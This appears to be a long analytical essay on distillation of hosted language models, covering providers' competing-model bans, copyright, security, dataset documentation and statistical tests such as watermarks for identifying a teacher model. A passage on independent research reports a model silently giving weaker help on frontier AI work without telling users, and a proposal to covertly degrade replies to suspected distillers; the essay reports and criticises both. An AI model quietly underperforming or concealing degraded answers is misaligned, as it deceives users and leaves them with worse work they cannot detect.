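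Kratsios extended the argument to politics, warning that distillation can strip out guardrails meant to keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude to write evasive political replies would be an example. But student models also copy political content, so a laboratory that trained on a hosted model's ordinary answers about Chinese politics might end up with a franker model than it wanted.

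Missing safeguards are equally dangerous however the developer trained the model. The case for the bans depends on whether distillation adds to that danger, and Sokhansanj says too little is known about this. He suggests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether people could get the same help from existing open-weight models.

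The bans also apply equally to careful and careless developers. Firm B breaks no promise by training on a public file, but a firm that opened an account to collect Claude's refusals for its own chatbot would break the same clause as one that collected only coding answers. A provider chiefly worried about unsafe student models could let other developers train on its safety data. That would probably improve the models' behaviour more than a rule that the least careful laboratories ignore.

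### Return on investment

A distiller avoids part of the cost of developing a leading model. A June article in Just Security, an online journal, argues that laboratories undermine the economics of American AI when they extract capabilities without paying for the computing, engineering and safety work behind them. This could also affect safety, because a company that spends heavily on safety testing has a reason to spend less if it must compete with one that copies capabilities and skips the tests.

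DeepSeek became famous for a reported training cost of $5.6 million, but the September advisory argues that this figure leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, is a more recent example of the price pressure. The German broadcaster DW reported that it rivalled Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98 per cent of customers, a difference of one or two per cent isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more for.

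The Trump administration claims that Moonshot distilled Fable to make K3, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only on 9 June, so Fable's outputs could have gone into the last stage of K3's training but are unlikely to explain most of K3's ability.

Distillers pay for access, at least when they use ordinary accounts. Lambert writes that if Chinese laboratories were simply paying for normal use of the API, he would have little sympathy for providers who want the government to step in. Sokhansanj adds that the providers built their own models on open-source software, published research and other people's writing, and improve those models with data from their users.

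Competing-model clauses are also a blunt way to protect an investment. Unlike patents, they have no end date. A firm that collected replies in 2024 from a since-retired model is still barred from training a rival on them, even though the provider no longer earns anything from that model. A provider could instead sell training rights at a higher price and earn money from customers willing to follow the rules.

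### National security

The US limits China's access to advanced chips, and distillation weakens those limits if it lets a laboratory reach the same result with less computing power. Anthropic argues that fast Chinese progress doesn't show that chip controls have failed, because much of that progress depends on American models and large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Anthropic has long supported chip controls, so it has a reason to prefer this reading. The delay at Z.AI gives Anthropic's argument some outside support.

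There is better public evidence for military use. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws on dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and concludes that China's armed forces and police use models built partly by distilling Western ones. Reuters, in a report republished by MyJoyOnline, examined more than 80 papers and patents, some from Jamestown's research, and found that military researchers had trained smaller, specialised systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

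A competing-model clause is poorly suited to preventing this. A small system that sorts intelligence reports for an army doesn't compete with ChatGPT, so the clause might not cover it. Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude in China applies however the buyer plans to use the replies.

Sokhansanj therefore recommends that the government focus on access. It could help providers share information about fraudulent accounts without breaking antitrust law, and prosecute people who use false identities to regain access after a provider has banned them. This policy would cover a weapons laboratory even if the laboratory trained no models, and it would not affect firm A.

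### Training on other people's work

Providers trained their models on books, journalism and web pages, mostly without asking the authors. *Live by the free-content-for-training sword* calls it inconsistent for providers to claim a right to do this while denying it to anyone who wants to train on their outputs. It cites court documents suggesting that large laboratories also used pirated books. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, notes that Anthropic's complaint closely resembles those that writers and artists make about AI companies.

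The US government now has the same problem. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement in the copyright case between OpenAI and publishers including The New York Times. The department argued that training on copyrighted text is fair use, called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative", and warned that requiring licences for everything would favour foreign rivals that don't face the same rule. A week later, three other federal agencies published the advisory against Chinese distillation. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that the government can't consistently hold both positions.

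Providers have two main replies. One is that fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, and doesn't excuse breaking a promise or lying about who you are. The distiller accepted a contract, whereas the novelist and the AI company never had one. This reply is sound but limited, because many websites also have terms that forbid scraping, and Anthropic is in a dispute with Reddit over such terms.

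The other reply is that a student chatbot competes directly with its teacher, while a chatbot trained on newspapers is a different product from a newspaper. Publishers dispute this, because people who get the news from a chatbot may stop reading newspapers. Willems (2025) concludes in *The Fair Use Paradox* that AI companies weaken their case against distillation the better they argue that their own training is fair use.

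American companies also distil one another's models. Sokhansanj reports that Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and said AI companies generally do this. xAI's own terms ban using its services to develop competing models.

The objection shows that providers hold two positions that are hard to reconcile, but not which one they should give up. Someone can consistently think that AI companies should have asked authors for permission and that distillers should ask AI companies. The objection does make a company's use of the word "theft" less convincing when the company defends similar copying of its own, but it doesn't excuse using 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

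Some programmers have written the objection into a licence. GPU Mode, a community that publishes programming problems for AI chips, put one of its projects under the "June 9 Researcher Reciprocity License", named after the date of Fable 5's release. The licence's short version is "If you train on it, you let us generate." According to GPU Mode's *reference kernels*, AI companies may train on the project only if their own terms don't stop its contributors from using their models in certain ways.

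### Harm to competition

Companies rarely have to help their rivals. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the models' safety documentation, argues that Anthropic has fully legitimate reasons to stop other developers from using its best models to build competing ones, even if its motives are partly commercial.

That argument is convincing when only one company among many has such a clause. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all have one, so a customer can't avoid it by switching between them. Sokhansanj warns that a few firms could end up learning from everyone else while forbidding others to learn from them. He opposes new property rights in outputs for that reason.

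Several large companies share part of this concern. In the summer of 2026, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and others signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models. They warned policymakers not to confuse legitimate techniques, including distillation, with misappropriation (quoted in Willison, 2026). They also argued that relying on a few closed models is risky because outsiders may be unable to detect when those models fail. According to AI News, they want lawmakers to deal with misappropriation through targeted legal and commercial measures. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or open-weight models, so they would gain from the policy they recommend.

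Jenkins raises a related concern under European and British competition law. Anthropic stopped customers from using its cheaper subscriptions with outside coding tools, which pushes them towards its own tool or its more expensive API. She thinks such restrictions deserve closer scrutiny if the provider has significant market power, because they make it harder for a business to use several companies' models side by side.

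The bans have also changed which models developers use to generate training data. DeepSeek R1 generated the chat and safety replies for Olmo 3, and Z.AI's GLM-5 generated chat data for NVIDIA. American agencies accuse both Chinese companies of distilling American models. If DeepSeek did so before it trained R1, some of Olmo 3's behavior may come indirectly from GPT or Claude, mixed with whatever DeepSeek added. The American providers' rules would then have failed to keep their models' values out of a competing model, and would have made those values harder to trace.

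### Limits on independent alignment research

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction that made it give weaker help with "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems for large training runs, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed the restriction in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

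The restriction was separate from Fable's safeguard against distillation, which openly passed suspicious requests to an older model. But Anthropic's reasons for the restriction overlapped with the case for the bans. It didn't want to speed up developers whose safeguards might be worse than its own. It also noted that its terms already forbade competing models, but that the developers it most wanted to slow down were the most willing to break those terms.

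Alignment researchers objected that they couldn't tell whether the restriction covered their work. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), by a safety researcher, points out that training models to be safe and studying their inner workings use much the same methods as building them. Almost none of the author's friends in the field could say whether their projects would trigger the restriction. Users also couldn't report mistakes they couldn't see, so Anthropic would have lost the complaints that had helped it correct earlier safeguards.

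Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that the policy wouldn't even slow the frontier down, because Anthropic would keep using its top model for its own research while others fell behind (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Anthropic apologised and changed the policy within two days. In the revised system card, Anthropic describes a safeguard that visibly hands flagged requests to an Opus model. The company warned that this version would flag more legitimate requests. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had already lost access to Fable for part of a session while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper.

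The reversal did not change the contract. A university laboratory that wants to train a small model on 10,000 of Claude's replies still needs Anthropic's permission. For many questions, it could use an open-weight teacher instead. But an experiment on Qwen can't establish whether Claude or GPT passes its dispositions to other models, and the outputs of Claude and GPT have spread furthest. The company that decides whether to allow an experiment on its own model also has an interest in the result.

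A standing exception for research, like the addendum that Davidson and colleagues propose, would do providers little harm. A student model used only in the laboratory takes no customers from anyone, and the provider could still limit the number of replies and require researchers to give their names. The arguments from safeguards, investment and national security give little reason to refuse such an exception.

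Technical defences can obstruct the same researchers even when the contract allows their work. Anthropic now limits how API customers can alter a conversation's history, which it calls "preserved thinking". Anthropic says the limits apply to every API account using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 using several other models. They may also affect researchers who test a model by rewriting its earlier turns.

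In September, the three US agencies recommended a policy close to the one Anthropic had dropped. Providers would subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers without telling them, but would inform legitimate researchers. The Next Web objected that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know they had been altered.

For synthetic alignment data, the damage would spread further. If a provider wrongly suspected firm A, it could quietly make some of the 50,000 replies worse. A would publish them with the correct model name, date and settings, and firm B would then train its chatbot on them.

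## How well is synthetic training data documented today?

Firm A recorded the model's name, the date and the settings, but publishers often record less. Nobody appears to have counted how often published datasets name the model that generated them, but audits of licences and sources suggest that the records are poor and get worse each time someone reuses the data. One reason is that researchers designed the usual documentation formats for data from people. Another is that an honest record can expose its author to a complaint from the model's provider.

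### What the usual formats cover

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists their headings as motivation, composition, collection process, processing, uses, maintenance and distribution. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements (2018), which are meant for language data, cover the reasons for choosing the text, the language variety, the demographics of speakers and annotators, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, and the characteristics of the text.

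Google researchers introduced data cards in 2022 as structured summaries for everyone who handles a dataset, including people who never open the files. A dataset card on Hugging Face is the README page that visitors see first. It starts with a short machine-readable header, which gives details such as licence and language, followed by free text. Firm B would most likely have read a dataset card before downloading the replies.

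A data statement fits those replies badly because the "speaker" is a hosted model, which has no age or native language. If a model also rated the replies, the annotator has neither. A datasheet could hold nearly everything about the run, since firm A could describe its API calls under collection and its filters under processing. But no heading requires the details that matter for generated text. A could write only "replies from a large language model" under collection. It could write something under every heading and still leave out all of the following.

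| Fact about the 50,000 replies | Where it would fit in a datasheet | What firm B can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the teacher | Collection process | Test the same model for unwanted dispositions |
| System prompt | Collection process | Separate A's instructions from the provider's training |
| Sampling settings, which control how random the replies are | Collection process | Repeat the run |
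| Filters | Processing | Learn what A removed, such as refusals |
| The provider's terms on the day | Distribution | Check what A had promised |
| The values A was aiming at | Motivation | Tell an intended slant from an accident |

The last of these is the hardest to learn from an ordinary card, because "to improve safety" is an acceptable answer to a question about motivation. If A asked for neutral replies and got slanted ones, the slant is a defect that A would presumably want to hear about. If A wanted the slant, the dataset works as designed and B chose the wrong dataset. A written policy for the replies, like the one NVIDIA used for its safety data, would show which kind A wanted.

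A fuller record isn't difficult to write. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) names a single teacher, Mistral-Instruct-7b-v0.1, for all its synthetic text in an appendix. The appendix also describes the prompts and gives sampling parameters, including a top-p of 0.95 (the model picks only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability). Filtering was light, to remove gross errors without changing the data much. But this was pretraining data from an open-weight model, so naming the teacher carried no obvious risk.

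### The 2023 audit

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine learning researchers, published the best-known audit of training data in October 2023. Mahari and colleagues examined 1,858 datasets from 44 fine-tuning collections that experts had selected because they were widely used. For each dataset, they looked for the licence its creators had given and compared it with the one shown on three sites where people find data.

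An audit found that the licence was missing for 72 per cent of datasets on GitHub, 69 per cent on Hugging Face and 70 per cent on Papers with Code. The auditors reduced the missing share to about 30 per cent by searching papers and repositories by hand. The sites also put datasets in a more permissive category than the auditors did, in 29 per cent of cases on GitHub, 27 per cent on Hugging Face and 16 per cent on Papers with Code. The auditors think contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

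The figures for overly permissive labels include missing licences as well as wrong ones. The auditors classed 432 datasets as non-commercial or academic only. Hugging Face listed 122 of these as open to commercial use and gave no licence for another 217. Only the remaining 93 showed any sign of a restriction. A company that relied on the site's labels would have missed the restriction on about four in five of the 432 datasets.

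Some of those restrictions came from hosted models' terms. OpenAI's terms of use were the second most common entry in the audit's list of licences, at 12.3 per cent. Mahari and colleagues counted them as a non-commercial licence to simplify the analysis, although they are a contract rather than a licence. Synthetic datasets made up 45.5 per cent of the restricted group and 12.8 per cent of the commercially usable group.

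The audit is three years old, and its rates are for licences, which are only a rough guide to other kinds of record. It sampled popular datasets, whose creators probably documented them better than most.

### Recent counts

The closest recent measurement also concerns licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traces 3,338 datasets on Hugging Face into 6,664 models and then into 28,516 applications on GitHub. It then examines chains in which every item carried an MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause licence. These permissive licences all require anyone who passes the material on to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices.

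Of 1,015 datasets with such a label, 96.5 per cent lacked the full licence text, and only 2.3 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice. Among the GitHub applications, 74.2 per cent had both. Of the models trained on datasets that came with the right notice, only 27.6 per cent kept it.

The study also gives some indication of how often model developers name their training data. Jewitt and colleagues began with 152,246 models that had at least one "like" or were ancestors of one that did. They could connect 39,942 of these, about 26 per cent, to a training dataset named by the model's developer or by the developer of an earlier model in the same line. Nearly a fifth of the 12,514 dataset names that developers had entered matched nothing the researchers could find on the site.

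The audits don't measure what share of datasets name their teacher. A publisher who carelessly left out the licence file may still have described the teacher in detail. Conversely, if firm A puts an MIT label and the full licence text on its replies, B learns what A permits but nothing about the provider whose model wrote them. Since the audits found that so many datasets lack even a licence file, which is easy to add, it is unlikely that most cards contain a system prompt or the date of a provider's terms.

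### Tülu 3

Careful teams do much better. For Tülu 3, for example, Lambert and colleagues traced the parts of public datasets by hand, because many are assembled from other datasets, and kept only the parts with clear licences. They left out ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations, and also HelpSteer2, because its prompts drew on ShareGPT.

Hosted models wrote the responses to about 46 per cent of the prompts the same team used for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o wrote about 220,000 mathematics solutions and 30,000 examples of following precise instructions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 35,000 Python programs. Another 100,000 conversations came from the GPT-4 part of WildChat. GPT-4o also wrote new replies to 50,000 prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, because the original replies came from a weaker model.

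The two decisions concern different permissions, although they look inconsistent. ShareGPT lacked its users' consent. With GPT-4o, the institute was itself the customer, and any objection would have come from OpenAI. A check of dataset licences doesn't reveal that objection, because the competing-model clause is in the provider's contract with its customer. Whichever model wrote the text, a dataset can pass such a check if its publisher had the right to license it and said so.

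Lambert and colleagues documented their data in unusual detail, printing many of their generation prompts and giving the dated version of GPT-4o. However, they named the teacher for the Python programs only as "claude-3-5-sonnet", and Anthropic released two different models under that name in 2024. Anyone who wanted to test the teacher for an unwanted disposition would have to guess which model to test. This matters little for Python programs, but it would have mattered a good deal for the safety data.

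### Agaram 2.5B

In October 2026 a team of three released a Tamil chat model that they had trained from scratch for about $13,900, a figure that includes the cost of an earlier model. Their report, *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026), describes a rule for what they call frontier models (Claude, Codex, GPT and Gemini). These models were allowed to plan the work, write code and write the user's side of training conversations, but not to write the assistant's replies, which came mostly from Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B.

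The rule separates user messages from replies for a technical reason. In their fine-tuning, only the assistant's replies count towards the loss, so the model takes the user's messages as input without learning to write them. The providers' terms don't make this distinction. OpenAI's definition of output covers user messages written by its model as well as replies. The rule therefore keeps the provider's style out of the student model, but if a small Tamil model counts as a competitor, the rule doesn't settle whether the training breaches the terms.

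The team then audited their own data. They found four kinds of material from frontier models.

| Material | Written with | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| User's side of 1,056 conversations | Codex | Fine-tuning; 1,043 remain in the released model's data |
| 37 lines in 122 questions and answers about the model's identity | Claude | Fine-tuning of an earlier preview model only |
| Tamil translation of Alpaca, 51,699 rows | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | Last stage of pretraining |
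| Tamil Orca, 93,932 rows | GPT-4 and Gemini | Last stage of pretraining |

Kumaresan and colleagues count only the Claude lines as an exception to the rule, because some of them were assistant answers. They are few, concern the model's name and makers, and aren't in the released model's data.

The two public datasets are more important for embedded values. They made up about 15 per cent of the documents in a pool of instruction data that supplied 3 per cent of all pretraining tokens. The team admitted them by a different route, which required public datasets to have an open licence, and decided not to consider how the publisher had generated the text. The released model was fine-tuned from a base that had already trained on both datasets in full, so its training included more than 145,000 rows that came from hosted models, even though the team took real trouble to keep such models out of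 its replies.

The team could find this out because it had kept an inventory of every pretraining document and a history of each fine-tuning set. The history was detailed enough to show that none of 317 assistant replies that Codex had edited reached the fine-tuning data. Outsiders can't repeat the audit because the team has not released the training corpus. But the team volunteered details it had reason to leave out, which makes its account more believable than a plain statement that no frontier model was involved.

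### How the origin of data gets lost

Most developers don't have a history of their training data because much of it reaches them through several other people. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a report on a small model that screens prompts for attacks, gives unusually exact figures. Its developers generated 5,300 of their 464,092 training rows with a language model. Roughly 38,000 more rows are tagged "synthetic" but came from other people's collections. Readers can't tell from the report which model wrote these rows, which make up nearly nine in ten of the synthetic total.

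Merging on this scale is normal. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) started with 83 popular post-training datasets and had AI agents read the cards, papers, code repositories and blog posts to find what each one contained. They repeated the process for every source they found, and people checked the doubtful cases. This produced a total of 430 datasets with 971 links between them, which the researchers describe as "largely undocumented". *OpenDataArena* (2025) likewise found that data made entirely from scratch is scarce.

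Developers lose track of even large overlaps between datasets. Li and colleagues found that 46.5 per cent of one collection, open-instruct-v1, was redundant because it contained both a dataset and a larger set that already included it. The mathematics dataset Caco-1.3M doesn't list the benchmark Omni-MATH among its sources, but it contains 38 per cent of the benchmark's questions, which came from two other datasets. A few hundred evasive replies about China could enter a dataset unintentionally in the same way, and they would be harder to recognise than benchmark questions.

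Each point on the map is a dataset, so a link shows that one dataset came from another but doesn't necessarily identify the model that wrote the text. Li and colleagues also warn that their agents can't recover a source that a publisher failed to report or deliberately hid. General chat data appears shallow on the map, with an average depth of 1.05 steps compared with 2.92 for mathematics. People may collect chat data from original sources, or they may document it less, and the map doesn't show which.

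Relicensing removes another clue to where data came from. The dataset card for the Tamil translation of Alpaca lists the licence as GPL-3.0, which allows commercial use, but the original Alpaca data is under a non-commercial licence, partly because of OpenAI's terms. Someone who reads only the translation's card won't see the restriction or the hint about why it was there. Mahari and colleagues found in 2023 that people who repackage data frequently replace its licence conditions with stricter or looser ones.

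Rewriting text makes its source even harder to recover. A search for Alpaca's English sentences won't find their translations in a Tamil dataset, and paraphrasing can defeat the same search within one language. Sometimes a dataset keeps its name after its text has changed. Tülu 3's version of WildGuardMix has replies from GPT-4o, so anyone who looks up the original dataset to find the teacher model will get the wrong answer. In the invented case, a middleman might translate firm A's replies into German, merge them with ten other datasets and label the result Apache-2.0. Each step is ordinary work, and B would have no reason to suspect that a hosted model was involved.

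Even a perfect record of how a dataset was generated may omit a hosted model's contribution, because an open-weight teacher may itself have learned from a hosted one. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) shows how the hosted model's text could reach the new dataset. When researchers gave a model only the formatting that normally surrounds a conversation, it produced text resembling examples from its own post-training. Developers have used the same technique to generate training data. If the open-weight model had trained on a hosted model's replies, some of the generated data could be close copies of those replies, attributed to the open-weight model.

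Olmo 3's reliance on DeepSeek R1 may be an example of this, if the American accusations against DeepSeek are correct. Agaram's rule has the same limit. Kumaresan and colleagues can check every reply they took from Gemma, but they don't have Gemma's training data, so they can't rule out that a hosted model shaped it. Their card can correctly name Gemma as the teacher and still omit where some of its dispositions came from.

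### The disclosure dilemma

A publisher who knows the teacher model may still prefer not to name it, because a dataset card with the teacher's name, the date and the words "for training chat models" could supply most of the proof a provider needs for a contract claim. Those three facts are also among the most useful things B could learn.

The risk of naming the teacher model depends on which model it was and how the data was used. A publisher that names DeepSeek's hosted model does not admit a breach of terms, because DeepSeek allows distillation. A firm that used GPT-4o for an in-house classifier can rely on OpenAI's exception. The risk is greatest for publishers who used an American hosted model to make data for general chatbots, which is also the data whose values a user would most want to trace.

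Agaram's report contains an unusually open example of documentation, although it concerns scanned books. The team used tools from Sarvam AI and Bodhan AI to extract text from page images. Sarvam's terms restrict training on its output without written permission, and the licence for Bodhan's tool treats a model trained substantially on its output as a derivative. Text from the two tools made up less than 1 per cent of each stage of pretraining. The team wrote to both companies on 10 October. Sarvam replied without granting permission, and Bodhan hadn't replied by 26 October. Kumaresan and colleagues released the model anyway, named the material in a notice and said they were seeking legal review. If they had just called the material "digitised books", probably nobody would have asked about it.

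So far, researchers seem to risk little by naming the models that generated their data. Stanford named OpenAI's model when it released Alpaca in 2023, the Allen Institute named GPT-4o and Claude a year later, and no provider of a general-purpose model is known to have sued over such a disclosure. A company has more to lose, because its provider could close an account that its products depend on. Developers also have reasons for not disclosing sources that are unrelated to fear of the provider. In 2023, before the large distillation disputes, Mahari and colleagues blamed missing records on the effort of attributing so many sources and on growing scrutiny of copyright.

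*It's All Training* identifies one of its teacher models only as a "frontier LLM", and readers can't tell whether the vague wording is due to a contract, habit or a wish for brevity. A cautious developer has to treat every such gap as a possible problem, and may reject harmless data because its publisher was careless. Less cautious developers may find the gap convenient, because they can't be accused of ignoring a restriction nobody told them about.

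Laws that require developers to disclose their training data make it riskier to withhold that information, but a firm that has to name the model that generated its data could still expose itself to a claim that it broke the provider's terms. Providers could remove that risk by promising not to use an accurate dataset card as evidence against the developer who wrote it. They would give up some evidence for lawsuits they have so far chosen not to bring, and in return they could see where their models' outputs had gone.

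## Can outsiders tell which model produced the training data?

Firm C has a chatbot with a political slant and no record of where its training data came from. If the firm knew which hosted model had written the data, it could test that model for other slants. The model's provider may want the same information as evidence that a rival trained on its outputs.

Outsiders can sometimes tell. The best published tests usually identify the model that produced the data (the teacher) from a short list, but one of them requires token probabilities from the model trained on that data (the student) and does worst on replies without written-out reasoning. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the teacher's text, can leave a trace in the student even if only one to ten per cent of the training data carries it. This helps only if the provider was already watermarking when the data was generated.

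Statistics can support the finding that a student model trained on some AI-written text, or that it trained on one particular teacher's text, but not that its developer broke a contract. People often confuse these three findings.

### Self-description, style and wording

Anyone can ask a chatbot who made it. A wrong name is only a reason to run a better test, because a student model can learn the name "ChatGPT" from conversations posted on the web, and a deployer can set any name in the system prompt. *Just Ask* counted wrong answers, but its count doesn't give an error rate for this test, because outsiders don't know what most of the models it tested were trained on.

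Comparing the student's writing with that of possible teachers also needs only text. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text from each of five open-weight teachers, then tried to identify each student's teacher. Similarity of wording was barely better than guessing, scoring about 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one set of science questions, a student of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote more like the 70-billion-parameter version than like its own teacher.

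Sentence structure worked better. The researchers labelled each word by part of speech, found the most common sequences of four labels (such as determiner, adjective, noun, preposition), and trained a classifier to recognise each teacher by the sequences it used most. The classifier identified the right teacher for 51 to 71 per cent of students' texts, depending on the task, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It was right 55 per cent of the time for general instructions, the task closest to alignment data.

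That evidence is far too weak to justify accusing anyone. The classifier also has to choose one of its five candidates, even if the real teacher isn't among them. Wadhwa and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning, a mixture of teachers, or teachers that share training data could make the teacher harder to identify.

### Was any of the data synthetic?

An auditor may only want to know whether a model trained on any AI-written text at all. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to find out on small models that classify or summarise text. The auditor trains two groups of reference models for the same task, one on human text only and the other on data that includes AI-written text. Models in the second group tend to be more confident about AI-written inputs. The auditor picks the confidence level that best separates the two groups, then sends the suspect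 model about 200 inputs and checks whether its confidence is above or below that level.

This gave the right answer for about 87 per cent of classifiers and 88 per cent of summarisation models. The auditor needs no access to the suspect model's weights, but does need suitable human and synthetic data to train the reference models.

Wu and colleagues deliberately left out large language models. The finding would mean little for a chatbot like firm B's, because models write nearly all the replies in recent open post-training recipes and anyone would expect a positive result. The finding would be more useful to a hospital that bought a classifier whose seller claimed to have trained it on real patient records.

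Firm B could also screen a dataset before training on it. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) score a body of text by how varied its vocabulary is, how many rare phrases it contains, and how much its predictability varies across three small language models. They compare the score with that of human text from before chatbots were common. A simple way of setting the threshold for flagging text produced four times as many false alarms as intended, until they replaced it with a more careful one. Their tests were small and in English, and the score doesn't identify the model that wrote the text.

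### Tests for a particular teacher

A student should find its teacher's replies less surprising than another model's replies. In practice, some models write text that every model finds easy to predict, so a direct comparison often picks the wrong teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with an earlier version of the student. Let ℓ be a model's average surprise per token when it processes a candidate teacher's reply, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each token. The candidate's score is

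ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(student)

Suppose training lowered the student's surprise at Claude's replies from 1.30 to 1.10 and at Gemini's from 1.20 to 1.15. Surprise is now slightly lower for Claude's replies than for Gemini's, but the drop for Claude's, which was four times as large, is better evidence that Claude produced the training data.

The tester needs token probabilities from both versions of the student, but only ordinary text from the candidates, so a hosted model can be a candidate. Outsiders with enough computing power could run the test if firm B had built its chatbot on a public base model and released the chatbot's weights, but not if B kept the weights private and returned only text.

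Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned small models on text from three known teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved. Their method picked the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough. The method also picked DeepSeek R1 out of ten candidates for seven publicly released models known to have trained on R1's outputs.

These results assume that the real teacher is on the list of candidates. It is harder to decide whether any of the candidates taught the student. The researchers test this by checking how far the top candidate leads the second, and the test detected 13 of the 19 students. The six it missed were all taught by Llama 3.3 70B, the only one of the three teachers that didn't write out its reasoning.

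False alarms depended on how the researchers set the threshold. When they removed the real teacher from the list, the test should have named no model. It wrongly named one in 0 of 19 cases when the threshold came from data that included other students of the same teacher, and in 5 of 19 when the threshold came only from other teachers' students.

When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method identified none of the seven R1 students. This is a serious obstacle because hosted reasoning models often show customers only an answer or a summary of the reasoning. Unusual instructions to the teacher also make it harder to identify. With a specialised prompt that changed Llama's style, the method found the right teacher for two of four students, or three of four after the researchers showed the candidates examples of each student's writing. Firm A's system prompt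 might have a similar effect.

A method from September does better and doesn't need an earlier version of the student. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares the student's responses with each candidate teacher's, then adjusts for differences in the average level and spread of the similarity scores. With thresholds fitted on other models, the method detected 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. It made no false attributions when the researchers removed the real teacher from the candidates.

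The conversation result is encouraging for alignment data, but zero false alarms in 19 tries is weak protection for an accused firm. Even a test with a 14 per cent false-alarm rate would have about a one in twenty chance of producing none in 19 independent tries. The student models were also small, at 1.5 to 4 billion parameters.

Rawat and colleagues tested only students with a single teacher in the last stage of training, and real models have more complicated histories. If a middleman had a second model paraphrase firm A's replies, they don't know whether their method would identify the original teacher, the paraphraser or neither.

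They also applied the method to some disputed cases. QwQ-32B looked like a student of DeepSeek R1, and R1 looked like a student of either OpenAI's o1 or an early version of QwQ. QwQ-32B and R1 were both teachers for Olmo 3, so its data may derive indirectly from earlier teachers.

Part of the case that DeepSeek R1 was trained on o1's text rests on characters outside the basic English set, such as special dashes and mathematical symbols. o1 uses many of them, and training on its text lowers a student model's measured surprise at them. In four students known to have trained on o1's text, the gap in surprise between the plain and the original characters was 0.057 to 0.073. R1's gap was 0.937, which is suspiciously large, possibly because the researchers had to compare R1 with a much older DeepSeek model. The gap may therefore reflect everything that changed between the two. The researchers call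 these results preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the work and has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

### How a watermark test works

Most text watermarks go back to two proposals. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, suggested one in 2022, and *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other. In the 2023 method, before the model chooses each token, the software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to pick a random share of the vocabulary, called the green tokens. It then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can work out which tokens were green at each point and count how many appear in the text.

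A model that trains on this text can pick up the same slight preference. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if it carries over in this way. To test a student model, the provider feeds it watermarked text and records the token to which it assigns the highest probability at each position. If the student has never trained on text with this watermark, those tokens should be green about as often as chance predicts.

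Let g be the share of tokens that are green by chance, T the number of choices scored and G the number that turn out green. The test statistic is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Suppose a quarter of tokens are green. The provider scores 10,000 choices and finds that 2,700 are green, when 2,500 would be expected by chance. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 43.3, so the excess of 200 is about 4.6 standard deviations. An unexposed student would score that high about twice in a million tests.

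That is strong evidence that the student trained on text carrying this watermark, but it doesn't measure how much of the training data carried it. The two-in-a-million figure also isn't the probability that the developer is innocent. A provider that tests thousands of models has to account for the higher chance of at least one false alarm.

With more choices, a smaller excess gives the same z. An excess of about 0.4 percentage points at 225,000 choices would give the same z as 2 points at 10,000. Small errors in the assumptions also matter more when there are more choices.

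Repetition is the main danger, because the formula treats every choice as a separate random draw, but the same preceding tokens always produce the same green list. If a stock phrase occurs 300 times and its last word happens to be green, that single chance result adds 300 to the count. If each combination in the example had appeared four times, there would be only 2,500 separate draws, z would fall to about 2.3, and an unexposed student would score that high about once in a hundred tests.

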